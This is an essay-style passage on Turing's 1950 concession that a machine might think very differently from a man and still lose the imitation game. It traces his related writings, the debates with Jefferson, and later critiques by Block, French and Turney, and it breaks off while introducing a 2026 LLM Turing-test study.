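# Turing's remark that machines might think in ways very different from a man

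## The passage and the game it belongs to

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician who described the general-purpose computer on paper in 1936 and by 1950 was working with one of the first real ones, at Manchester. His best-known essay, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950. It proposed that people stop asking whether machines can think and ask instead how well a machine could do at a parlour game, which he called the imitation game and most people now call the Turing test. On the third page he considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a human being that it would lose the game. He called this objection very strong and answered it in half a sentence. The whole remark takes up five sentences of the 28-page paper.

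### How the game works

Turing first describes the game with three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. C may question either of them. The man tries to make C answer wrongly, so if C asks how long his hair is, he might reply that it is shingled, with strands of about nine inches. The woman tries to help C, probably best by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can write the same thing. The players type so that their voices don't reveal who they are. Turing thought the ideal arrangement was a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends its text along a wire) between the two rooms.

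Then a machine takes over the man's part. Turing asks whether the interrogator will now go wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. He offers this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" because he sees no good way to settle the older one. Settling it would mean working out the meanings of "machine" and "think" from how people use the words, and he thinks this would lead to something like an opinion poll, which he considers absurd.

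The players change over the course of Turing's paper. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings: man and woman (p. 433), machine and woman (p. 434), machine and machine (pp. 441 and 451–452), and machine and man (p. 442). Today "imitation game" usually means a looser version of the last, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. This is a forecast rather than a rule of the game, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out, one can adjust the percentage and the time without giving up the test.

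Turing had already described a similar game using chess in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", and wrote that he had tried a form of it. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026) examine this version in *Turing's First Imitation Game*. A player receives moves from another room and has to work out whether they come from a man or a "paper machine", a set of rules that a human operator follows by hand. Turing specified that the two human players should be rather poor at chess, while the paper machine played a "not very bad" game, so the contestants were roughly matched. The 1950 game does not match the contestants in this way, and the interrogator can raise almost any subject, including ones where people and machines differ greatly in ability.

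### Five sentences on page 435

Section 2 of the paper defends the new question. Just before the remark, Turing says it would be unfair to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The teleprinter makes both failings irrelevant, but it does not hide differences that show up in the typed answers.

The next paragraph begins with a possible criticism of the game, that "the odds are weighted too heavily against the machine". Turing then reverses the roles and says that a man who had to pretend to be the machine "would clearly make a very poor showing" because of his "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". He leaves the reader to infer that the man's failure would not show that he cannot think, and that a machine that fails to pass for a man may likewise have failed only at imitation.

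In the fourth sentence, Turing makes the point general by asking whether machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and yet is "very different from what a man does". By "ought" he means that the activity really deserves the name, so he is imagining a thinker that the interrogator would still identify as a machine. The concession consists of this question and the admission that follows it, "This objection is a very strong one".

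Turing replies in the rest of the fifth sentence that if someone can still build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection". He does not deny that a machine might think in some unfamiliar way, or that such a machine would lose. He claims that the objection stops mattering if some machine wins despite the odds. A page later he makes a similar point, that his criterion for thinking would be unsatisfactory only if digital computers could not give a good showing in the game. He did not believe this would happen (p. 436). His answer is conditional, and he wrote it before any machine could play.

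The concession does not appear among the nine objections that Turing sets out and answers in section 6, which fills nearly half of the paper. He also does not dismiss it, as he does some of those objections. He is "unable to accept any part" of the theological objection (that thinking belongs to the immortal soul), and he thinks the "heads in the sand" objection (that thinking machines would be too dreadful) is too slight to need refuting. Of the nine, he calls only the argument from extra-sensory perception strong ("quite a strong one"). He gives it more than a page and proposes putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

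Jack Copeland's introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing*, the 2004 collection he edited, quotes the criticism, the remark about arithmetic and the question, but leaves out the two clauses that follow. Without them, the question reads like Turing's own opinion in rhetorical form. In the full passage, Turing raises it as a criticism of his own game, grants it, and then sets it aside on a condition. Copeland wants to show that Turing was not defining thinking as success in the game. The possibility of something that thinks but would lose the game supports him even with the clauses restored, since Turing never takes the concession back. But someone who read only the shortened version would not know that Turing believed he had an answer.

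Copeland's page reference can also mislead. He cites the passage as p. 442, which is correct for the 2004 book. In *Mind* it is on p. 435, and p. 442 of *Mind* is where the fifty-year forecast stands, so two writers who both cite "Turing, p. 442" may have quite different claims in view. (Another reprint has the passage on p. 13.)

### The wrong sum

Arithmetic also comes up on the page before the passage, where Turing gives some sample questions that an interrogator might ask. One is a request to add 34957 to 70764. The answer given, after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

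The printed answer is what a person would get by forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds. In the units column, 7 and 4 make 11, which gives a 1 and a carry of 1. In the tens, 5, 6 and the carried 1 make 12, which gives a 2 and another carry of 1. In the hundreds, 9, 7 and the carried 1 make 17, so the correct digit is 7. Without that second carry the total is 16 and the digit becomes 6, but all the other digits are still correct. People often make this mistake when adding on paper, but a working adding machine doesn't.

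Turing does not say whether he made the mistake on purpose. He also does not say who is answering, since the replies are marked only with the letter A, which could stand for "answer" or for player A. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* takes the speaker to be a computer and the mistake to be deliberate, partly on the grounds that so brilliant a mathematician is unlikely to have left it there by accident. That reason seems weak, because Turing admits on p. 450 to doing calculations "in a hurried, slipshod fashion, taking risks".

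The better evidence, which IEEE Spectrum also uses, is on p. 448. There Turing discusses the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, and imagines an interrogator who sets some sums and identifies the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He answers that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right, but "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". The mistakes must also be suitable, since he adds that a mechanical fault would probably show itself in a poor choice of mistake. A dropped carry after half a minute fits this description very well. The slip was probably intended, though nothing in the paper proves it.

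The tactic has some support from actual games. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) cites Warwick and Shah's review of practical Turing tests, in which one judge correctly identified the human partly because of all the spelling mistakes.

Turing describes the same gap from the man's side on page 435 and from the machine's side on page 448. The man cannot become fast and accurate just by wanting to, but the machine can easily hide its speed and accuracy, so the passage's one example is a difference that a machine could get around. The objection keeps its force only if there are other differences that a machine could not hide so easily, and Turing names none.

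Near the end of the paper, Turing identifies a second source of mistakes. If engineers prepare a machine for the game by teaching it, much as one teaches a child, he expects "human fallibility" to come about "in a rather natural way", without special coaching, because learnt processes never give completely certain results (p. 459). In the printed sentence, however, fallibility is "omitted" in this natural way. Copeland presumes a misprint, while Gonçalves keeps the word and takes it to mean "left out of the teaching". On both readings, the errors come from learning and nobody has to program them in. Turing noticed the tension with his earlier remarks about deliberate mistakes and told the reader to reconcile the two.

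Gonçalves reconciles them by ruling out any machine specially prepared for the test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) imposes the same condition. This looks too strict. The sentence about fallibility is itself about "preparing our machine for its part in the imitation game", and in a BBC discussion in January 1952 Turing said that the machine would be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. A lecture from about 1951 does support Gonçalves. In it, Turing called it a "gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they build up a structure its makers had planned in advance. Turing was probably happy for a machine to pretend, but objected to makers passing off a finished design as learning.

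### What kind of difference, and what would follow from it

In the paragraph after his reply, Turing considers whether the machine's best strategy might be something other than behaving like a man. He thinks it unlikely that there is "any great effect of this kind", declines to go into the theory of the game, and assumes that the machine should try to give "answers that would naturally be given by a man". This assumption makes the objection harder to avoid, because if another strategy could win, a machine with an unfamiliar way of thinking might succeed without imitating a man.

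How much damage the objection does depends on what success in the game is supposed to establish. A sufficient condition is something whose presence is enough to establish a conclusion. A necessary condition is something without which the conclusion is false. Copeland illustrates the two with breathing: someone who breathes spontaneously is alive, so spontaneous breathing is sufficient for being alive, but it is not necessary, because a person can be alive without it (on a ventilator, for instance). For the game, the two claims would be:

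- Sufficient: if something plays the imitation game satisfactorily, it thinks.
- Necessary: if something thinks, it can play the imitation game satisfactorily. Whatever cannot play does not think.

Turing's concession describes a machine that thinks but cannot play the imitation game. A single real case would show that success in the game is not necessary for thinking, but it would not affect the claim that success is sufficient. Copeland therefore concludes that success is "arguably" sufficient for thinking but not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Turing in nearly the same way, but a little more cautiously: a machine that can hold a conversation with us gives us good grounds to credit it with intelligence. Further evidence could overturn a judgment based on good grounds, but not one based on a sufficient condition. The passage does not settle which of these Turing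 had in mind. He uses neither term there, and says only that we need not be troubled.

The phrase "very different from what a man does" is also somewhat loose. A machine may differ from a person in behaviour, giving answers that an interrogator could notice are unlike a person's. Or it may differ in method, reaching its answers by a different process, whether or not the answers show it. A computer that instantly returns the correct total, 105721, differs in behaviour. If its programmers make it wait half a minute and drop a carry, the difference in behaviour disappears, but the difference in method is if anything larger, because a person who knew the correct total would not deliberately work out a wrong one.

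Turing gives his own example of two machines that work on different principles but that an interrogator reading their typed answers would find very difficult to tell apart (pp. 451–452). A differential analyser was a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities, whereas a digital computer moves in distinct steps. Asked for the value of π, the analyser gives a slightly inaccurate figure. A digital computer cannot predict exactly which figure, but it can imitate the analyser by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of, say, 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06.

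In the passage on p. 435, the context suggests that "what a man does" means his behaviour. The complaint is about the odds in the game, and the man gives himself away by slowness and mistakes in arithmetic, both of which the interrogator can see. However, the phrase could also cover the process behind the behaviour. When a man adds two numbers, what he does might be typing the total or carrying the digits to reach it. Turing's wording therefore also allows for a machine that thinks by an inhuman process. But such a machine would be a reason to call the game unfair only if its process also showed in its answers.

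## How unlike a person Turing expected a thinking machine to be

Turing gave no example when he conceded that machines might think very differently from a man. But between 1948 and 1952 he discussed how machines would differ from people, in a report, a seminar, two BBC broadcasts, a letter and other parts of the 1950 paper. Some of these remarks suggest he expected a thinking machine to be quite unlike a person. Elsewhere, though, he proposed to model the brain, or to bring a machine up like a child.

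### The 1948 report

In "Intelligent Machinery", the report that contains the chess version of the game, Turing considered making a thinking machine by replacing all of a man's parts with machinery. He believed that engineers could imitate any small part of a man, but he rejected the full project as "altogether too slow and impracticable", as Gonçalves recounts. He preferred tasks that hardly need a body, such as chess. He thought learning languages would be more impressive because it is "the most human of these activities", but that it depended too much on sense organs and moving about.

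Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, bases her reading of Turing on the last section of his report, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing wrote there that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing's properties. We are unlikely to see intelligence if we can explain and predict the behaviour, or if there "seems to be little underlying plan". Two people might therefore disagree about the same machine because one had worked out its rules.

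Turing's remark about plans suggests that if a machine thinks in a way very different from a man, an observer may find no plan in what it does and conclude that it isn't thinking. Turing came close to this point again in 1950, when he wrote that most of the programs we could put into a machine would make it do things that we "cannot make sense of at all" or regard as random. He supposed that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation (p. 459). He seems to have had in mind failed programs rather than machines whose thinking we don't understand, but he did not explain how an observer could tell them apart.

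### Jefferson and the Manchester debates

On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a public lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, grief when its valves fuse, or misery at its mistakes. Most of his list describes a human being, but grief over a blown valve would be peculiar to machines.

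*The Times* printed Turing's response two days later. He saw no reason why a computer should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He added that judging by sonnets was perhaps a little unfair, since "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". Turing was joking, but his remark describes machines with their own taste in poetry and human readers who miss the point. An interrogator who asked for a sonnet might notice the difference. In the 1950 paper, by contrast, the player who is asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge replies "Count me out on this one", as many people would.

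The philosophy department at Manchester then held two discussions on mind and machine, in October and December 1949. Jack Copeland has edited rough notes of the first, on 27 October, as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. The speakers included Turing, Jefferson, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, the philosopher Dorothy Emmet, and the mathematician Max Newman, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park.

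Turing described a machine that goes back over the steps that led it to a contradiction. Jefferson thought this counted against the machine and asked whether human beings do that kind of thing. "Yes – mathematicians", said Turing. He defended the procedure by naming people who use it, rather than by arguing that a machine need not work as people do.

Polanyi argued that one can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet, and that nobody could discover the program inside even quite a simple machine. In the 1950 paper, he described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones (p. 453). Turing used this point to liken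 the mind to a machine, since we are "in the same position as regards the brain".

Emmet said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Turing replied that when he adds numbers on a blackboard, he consciously follows a method of addition while his neural mechanism works unconsciously, and he wanted to keep the two separate. This distinction complicates the idea of a "difference in method". A machine might carry digits exactly as a schoolchild does but have nothing like neurons underneath, or it might model the neurons and reach the total by steps that no person would consciously take.

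### Strawberries, and machines nobody understands

Turing answered Jefferson more fully in his 1950 paper (pp. 445–447). He argued that if we insist on feelings, the only way to be sure that a machine or a man thinks is to be that machine or man. People avoid this problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing thought Jefferson would probably accept the imitation game as a test if he heard a machine defend its own sonnet under questioning. In his example, the machine agrees that "a winter's day" would scan in place of "a summer's day", but says that nobody wants the comparison.

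The machine in this exchange sounds like a well-read English person. Turing never says that it feels anything, and he admits that consciousness is mysterious but does not think we need to solve that mystery first. So his answer to Jefferson allows for a machine that talks very much as we do but has no feelings, and equally for one that has them.

Turing is more definite about enjoying strawberries and cream, one of the things that people say a machine will never do. He writes that someone might possibly make a machine that enjoyed them, but that any attempt would be "idiotic" (p. 448). He still thinks the lack matters, because it contributes to other disabilities, such as the difficulty of a man and a machine having the same kind of friendliness that two men of the same race might have. Here he accepts a difference that could show in conversation and does not want to remove it.

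He also allows for machines that their makers do not understand. In section 3, two paragraphs after the concession, he wants to permit a machine that works but whose "manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors", because they built it largely by experiment (p. 435). He soon narrows the game to digital computers, but he returns to the idea in section 7, where he writes that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil will do (p. 458).

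These two remarks show that Turing didn't require a machine to work in a familiar or intelligible way to play the imitation game, but they don't necessarily predict that machines would have alien minds. A schoolteacher doesn't know what is going on inside a child's brain either, and a process that nobody can describe might still resemble ours.

### A child brought up to be an adult

The best evidence that Turing wanted a thinking machine to resemble a person is also in section 7. He proposes to simulate a child's mind and educate it, because writing a program to simulate an adult's would take too long. If this worked, "one would obtain the adult brain" (p. 456). He supposes that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In 1948 he had already described the cortex of a human infant as an "unorganised machine", a network whose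 useful structure has yet to develop.

The machine would differ physically from a human child. It would have no legs, so nobody could send it out to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. Turing thinks the other children would make too much fun of it at school. He isn't very worried about these differences, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate with each other.

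The machine might also learn differently from a child. Turing defines a punishment as a signal that makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward as one that makes them more likely, and he notes that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings" (p. 457). He also considers a machine that, unlike a child, has a complete system of logical inference built in from the start. When the teacher tells this machine to do its homework, it records that the teacher said so, combines this with the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, and derives a command that its construction makes it carry out. Turing mainly borrows the sequence of childhood, a simple beginning followed by teaching, and leaves the mechanism of learning open.

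Turing (1951) went further in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains". He began by admitting that most scientists probably considered this a newspaper stunt, and promised to explain the different views "not altogether impartially".

His argument depends on universality, the ability of a digital computer to imitate any machine of a very wide class if it has enough storage and speed and the right program. If real brains are a sort of machine, he said, then a suitably programmed computer "will behave like a brain". This is a conditional claim about what computers can do, and the likeness it describes is one of behaviour, though the sentence is sometimes taken as a plan to reproduce human thought. In the same talk he hoped that nobody would put great effort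 into giving machines distinctively human but non-intellectual features, such as the shape of the body. He expected the results to have "something like the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers".

A lecture from about the same year is harder to set aside, because in it Turing contends that machines could "simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2024, *Passed the Turing Test*). He says that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well in any range of tests, but that this would hardly be adequate proof, since a machine that could not learn would give itself away by repeating the same sort of mistake. Even here he writes about the mind's behaviour rather than its workings. But he clearly expected a machine's behaviour to be close to ours, which fits badly with the picture of a thinker whose answers are very different from a man's.

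### "Another species of the thinking genus"

Around June 1951, a few weeks after the broadcast, Turing wrote to Beatrice Worsley, a Mexican-Canadian computer pioneer. He doubted that she would find any essential difference between brains and computers by looking at neurons. He argued that if we can describe a neuron's behavior in terms of probabilities, a large and fast enough version of the Manchester machine could calculate "random samples" of how a mechanism made of neurons would behave. It would produce the sort of thing that such a brain might do, without predicting what a particular brain will do next. He thought the difference between the abilities of machines and brains was "largely a quantitative matter", and that any attempt to draw a sharp line between them would fail. People might never have enough storage, or they might have it and never find the program.

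He added that nobody would ever make a man in this way, and that the result would just be "another species of the thinking genus". Gonçalves, who published the letter, takes this to mean that a thinking machine is analogous to a person rather than identical to one.

Of all Turing's remarks, this one is closest to the concession, since he says outright that a machine could think without being a man. But it gives less support to the idea of a strange mind than it might seem to, because two species of one genus can be very similar. Turing had just been describing a machine that calculates the behaviour of neurons, which at that level would follow the brain's workings quite closely. If even this machine belongs to another species, the difference from us could simply be that it is a computer with no human body or upbringing.

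In another letter to Worsley, dated 11 June 1951, Turing discusses imitation in mathematical terms. He points out that a finite machine left to itself must eventually repeat itself, and so must the sequence it computes. In theory this makes it easy for one such machine to imitate another, but with this technique the imitating machine may have to be exponentially larger, presumably because a machine with *n* on–off switches has up to 2^*n* states and may pass through nearly all of them before it repeats. Imitation in this sense requires the machine to match the other's output, but not to have the same internal design.

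Method came up again in a radio discussion between Turing, Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, which the BBC recorded in London on 10 January 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum. The archive entry for the script by Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952), *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, gives the broadcast dates as 14 and 23 January. Newman said that if he had understood the test properly, "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method", but must abide by "the scoring on correct answers, found reasonably quickly". Proudfoot reports that Turing agreed.

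In the first half of his summary, Newman clearly says that a difference in method cannot count against a machine. The second half doesn't fit the 1950 game very well, because a machine may do better in that game by pausing for a long time and then giving a wrong total. It also doesn't affect the concession, because the machine that Turing worried about in 1950 loses because of its answers, without anyone looking behind the scenes.

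### Gonçalves and Proudfoot

Gonçalves reads the 1950 paper as an attempt to detach the word "thinking" from the human species, much as people once had to detach "universe" from the Earth. The letter to Worsley supports this reading, as does Turing's mockery of the wish to believe that man is "in some subtle way superior to the rest of creation" (p. 444). Yet Turing chose a human being as the standard. Gonçalves answers that Turing's opponents pushed him into it. Polanyi had dismissed chess because one can specify its rules, and Jefferson treated speech as the mark of human intelligence. Jefferson had also imagined a real tortoise meeting a mechanical one and finding it "a puzzling companion". Gonçalves thinks this scene, in which the real animal exposes the fake, explains the human player in the 1950 game. The dates fit and the resemblance is striking, but Turing never says that he got the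 idea from Jefferson.

Gonçalves also supplies some of the evidence on the other side. His doctoral thesis, *Machines will think* (2020), distinguishes the faculty that people have, "think1", from a mechanism that might make a machine talk equally well, "think2", and allows that the two might differ in essence. Yet it also concludes that Turing believed in a mechanical human "mindbrain" and intended to build a digital replica of it. These views are compatible because extending the word "think" beyond our species does not require the new thinkers to be unlike us. So even if Gonçalves is right about the word, this tells us little about how different Turing expected the machines to be.

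Proudfoot gives observers a much larger role. She compares intelligence to colour. On one theory, being red means looking red to normal people in normal conditions. Her version for computers is roughly that a real machine thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game where almost any question is allowed. She concludes that for Turing "no inner state or process constitutes thinking". Her main evidence is the 1948 section on intelligence as an emotional concept and a remark from the 1952 discussion. Turing said there that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking.

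If Proudfoot is right, an unfamiliar method is no obstacle to thinking. But both of her main quotations describe what people regard as intelligent, so they can be read as claims about psychology. In 1948 Turing also spoke of a "temptation to imagine intelligence", which sounds more like a warning about our judgments than an account of what makes them true. And in 1950 he complained that people who learn how a machine does something think the method "really rather base", whatever it is (p. 450). That is an odd complaint from someone who holds that our responses settle whether a machine thinks. Proudfoot can answer that only the average interrogator's response counts, and that person has not seen the method. She can also explain why Turing tests the interrogator, when a simpler test would just set the machine some problems.

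Her formula bears on the concession because it allows a machine to appear intelligent without passing for human. An interrogator might recognise a machine at once by its arithmetic and still be impressed by its conversation. The machine would lose the game, but it would appear intelligent, so by Proudfoot's wording it would think. Turing's scoring doesn't reflect this, since it counts only whether the interrogator makes the right identification.

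It is harder to say whether a machine that neither passes for human nor appears intelligent would count as thinking. Turing's phrase "ought to be described as thinking" implies that we could be wrong not to call it that, but he never said what would make us wrong. It might be some likeness to the brain's workings, success at tasks outside the game, or the judgment of a better-informed observer. He was also vague about how different from us a finished machine would be when it was not imitating anyone. His plan to educate it like a child suggests that it would be fairly similar. The joke about sonnets and the remark about strawberries suggest some difference, but Turing's friend and former student Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud with a giggle, so it is hard to know how seriously to take them.

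## What passing or failing the game would show

Turing's reply to the objection is an argument with two premises:

- Anything that plays the imitation game satisfactorily thinks.
- Someone can build a machine that plays it satisfactorily.

If any machine that wins the game can think, and at least one machine can win, then a machine can think. Both premises could be true even if some other thinking machine lost every game.

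The second premise matters because Turing had offered his question about the game as a replacement for "Can machines think?". If some machines could think but none could ever win, the answer to the old question would be yes and to the new one no, so the new question would be a bad replacement. Once a single machine wins, the answer to both is yes. This is probably why Turing says that we need not be troubled by the objection, rather than that it is mistaken. But his reply doesn't help us judge a particular machine that has lost. It may be unable to think, or it may think well but be bad at passing for a person, and we can't tell which from the result.

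### Why the game is not a definition

Commentators have often taken the game as a definition of thinking. The philosopher Ned Block calls it an "especially influential behaviorist definition of intelligence", meaning one that refers only to what a thing does. Copeland argues that Turing's concession that a thinking machine might lose rules out this reading, because under such a definition a thinking machine that lost would be a contradiction in terms. He adds that Turing called the game a "criterion" for thinking and said in the 1952 broadcast that he was not trying to give a definition.

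Copeland's inference seems right, but Turing could still have believed that winning guarantees thinking simply because of what "thinking" means. A definition would also require that anything that thinks can win, and his concession rules out only that requirement. Similarly, being a bachelor guarantees being unmarried, although many unmarried people are not bachelors.

The difference between what passing and failing would show also answers a common complaint, that the game is chauvinistic because it recognises intelligence only in things that can talk with us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "completely beside the point". The complaint would count against someone who held that only such things are intelligent, but Turing didn't. The entry gives its own example of an intelligent machine that would lose because it refuses on moral grounds to lie. When the interrogator asks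 whether it is a machine, it says yes.

If passing is only evidence that a machine thinks, as the same entry holds, failing must make it at least slightly less likely that the machine thinks. How much less depends on what share of thinking machines can pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a large group of machines think, and that 10 per cent of the thinkers pass but only 1 per cent of the others do. A machine that passes then has about a 91 per cent chance of being a thinker. One that fails still has about a 48 per cent chance, barely below the 50 per cent it had before playing. If 90 per cent of the thinkers could pass, a failure would reduce the chance to about 9 per cent. So we can't say how much a failure shows without knowing how many thinking machines are too unlike us to pass, which Turing left open.

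### A machine that only looks up its answers

In a 1956 passage that Copeland quotes, the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy described the opposite of the machine in Turing's concession, one that answers just like a person but doesn't think. In a game of fixed length the players can type only so many characters, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers could in principle write a sensible reply in advance for every point at which the machine has to speak, and store the replies in a table. The machine would then look up the conversation so far and type the matching reply. The table would include Turing's imagined exchange about the winter's day.

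Block developed the example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that whether something is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside it. The table differs from a person only in how it produces its answers. No question can expose it, because every answer is one that a person might have given. If the table doesn't think, then winning the game is not sufficient for thinking, and Turing's first premise is false.

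Copeland replies that nobody could build the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a calculation by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a table for a conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries, while the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. According to Copeland, the example shows only that an unthinking machine wins in some possible world very different from ours, and Turing needed his premise to be true only in the actual world.

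Copeland finds a hint of this answer in the 1952 broadcast. Newman said he could write a routine in an hour or two that would make the Manchester machine analyse chess completely, but that the result would take thousands of millions of years. Turing agreed that "all the real technical difficulty" would lie in this "time factor".

Block had already considered the point about feasibility. His argument, as quoted in lecture notes on Podchaser, "requires only that the machine be logically possible", because behaviourists generally presented their accounts as analyses of the concept. An imaginary counterexample is therefore enough to refute Turing if he meant that winning guarantees thinking by the meaning of the word, but not if he was talking about machines that engineers might actually build. The concession doesn't settle which he meant, since it rules out only a full definition. But Turing's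 reply is about whether such a machine "can be constructed", which favours Copeland.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. A table completed last year would contain this morning's news only by luck, and an interrogator who repeated a whole conversation word for word would get the same replies. But a single game of fixed length gives the interrogator little chance to exploit this repetition.

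Copeland's reply has a gap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in discussing a similar argument. Showing that one unthinking machine is too big for the universe doesn't show that every unthinking machine that could win is too big. There might be a much more compact way to produce convincing conversation without thought, and counting table entries can't rule that out.

### The seagull test

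In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepts that anything that passed the test would be intelligent, but objects that the test is so narrow that it is almost useless. He imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there fail to define flight, so they settle for a test. They watch a real seagull on one radar screen and the supposed flying machine on another, and run any experiments they like. If they can never tell which is which, the machine counts as flying.

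French's philosophers say that failing their test proves nothing. But helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds would all fail it, as would bullets and soap bubbles, and French suspects that only seagulls would pass, perhaps only seagulls from that island. He concludes that the philosophers have a test for flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull", and that Turing has a test for intelligence as practised by human beings.

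The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites French's paper as an example of the chauvinism charge and answers that Turing never made success a necessary condition. French says the same himself, so this doesn't address his main complaint. He worries that no machine will ever pass, so we will never learn anything about any machine from the test. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, illustrates this with a strength test that requires lifting a 5,000-pound rock with bare hands. Anyone who lifted it would certainly be strong, but nobody will, so the test is correct but useless. If he is right about the imitation game, Turing's first premise is true but his second is false, and his reply never applies.

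### "Flugly"

French thinks no machine would pass because an interrogator can ask what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on the mostly unconscious associations that people build up by living a human life. He asks, for example, how good a name "Flugly" would be for a child's teddy bear, for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film, or for a glamorous film star. Nobody has met the word before, but French expects most people to agree that it suits the bear and would be awful for the star. It brings to mind "cuddly", and "ugly" in the endearing sense of the Ugly Duckling. He also has people rate ordinary things in unusual roles, such as dry leaves as hiding places or radios as musical instruments.

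Before the game, the interrogator puts a long list of such questions to a random sample of people from the same population as the human player. French calls their answers the human subcognitive profile. In the game, the interrogator asks both players the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are statistically closer to the profile. French thinks this method would always expose a machine that had not lived as we have. It could even detect differences in the body. Someone born with eyes on their knees would have different associations with cycling and long trousers, and would fail without being any less intelligent. He accepts that many intelligent people from other cultures would fail too.

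The Stanford Encyclopedia entry doubts that people's answers are so uniform. At least one of its authors thinks "Flugly" a terrible name for a teddy bear, because it resembles a rude word from his college days. The entry also doubts that many interrogators would think of the method, and sees no reason why a machine that learns could not pick up the same associations that children do.

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, the computer scientist Peter Turney (2001) tried to answer the questions with a program that had no body. He used the search engine AltaVista, which then indexed about 350 million web pages in English. His method assumes that words that often appear near each other are associated. For the teddy bear, he took the pages that mention both "bear" and "teddy" and calculated the share on which "bear" appeared within ten words of a capitalised word beginning with "Flu".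 He did the same for the other two roles, then rescaled the shares so that the smallest became 1 and the largest became 10.

| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a match | Pages in all | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.00008 | 1 |
| an accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| a child's teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |

The program rated banana peels 1, radios 4 and coconut shells 10 as musical instruments, which is the order French expected. Turney fixed his procedure before running the searches and allowed himself one attempt per question. He checked the results only with an informal survey.

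The demonstration is less impressive in detail. The program used only the "Flu" in "Flugly", so it would have given the same ratings to any invented name beginning with those letters. The single match for the actress came from a page about an advertising campaign by a fluid milk board. The program rated the smells of a wet towel and a hospital corridor 5 out of 10 because it found no relevant pages and 5 was the default. A real interrogator with a hundred questions would have quickly identified it as a machine.

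But French's claim was about what is possible, and Turney's results do cast doubt on it. People write down much of what they associate with teddy bears, so a machine can learn some of it without having held one. French's scoring rule may even help such a machine. Individual people differ from the average, so a machine that had learnt the average answers well could match the profile more closely than its human opponent.

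Turney nevertheless agrees with French that the test is too strong, and says that "a truly alien intellect would be bound to fail". His program gets human-looking answers by a method very unlike a human's, but only because it draws on what people have written. Its success doesn't help a thinker whose answers really differ from ours.

### A machine that passed, and failed, with the same model

Since then, machines have begun to pass. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen. After at most five minutes, each interrogator had to say which was human. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Everyone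 played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

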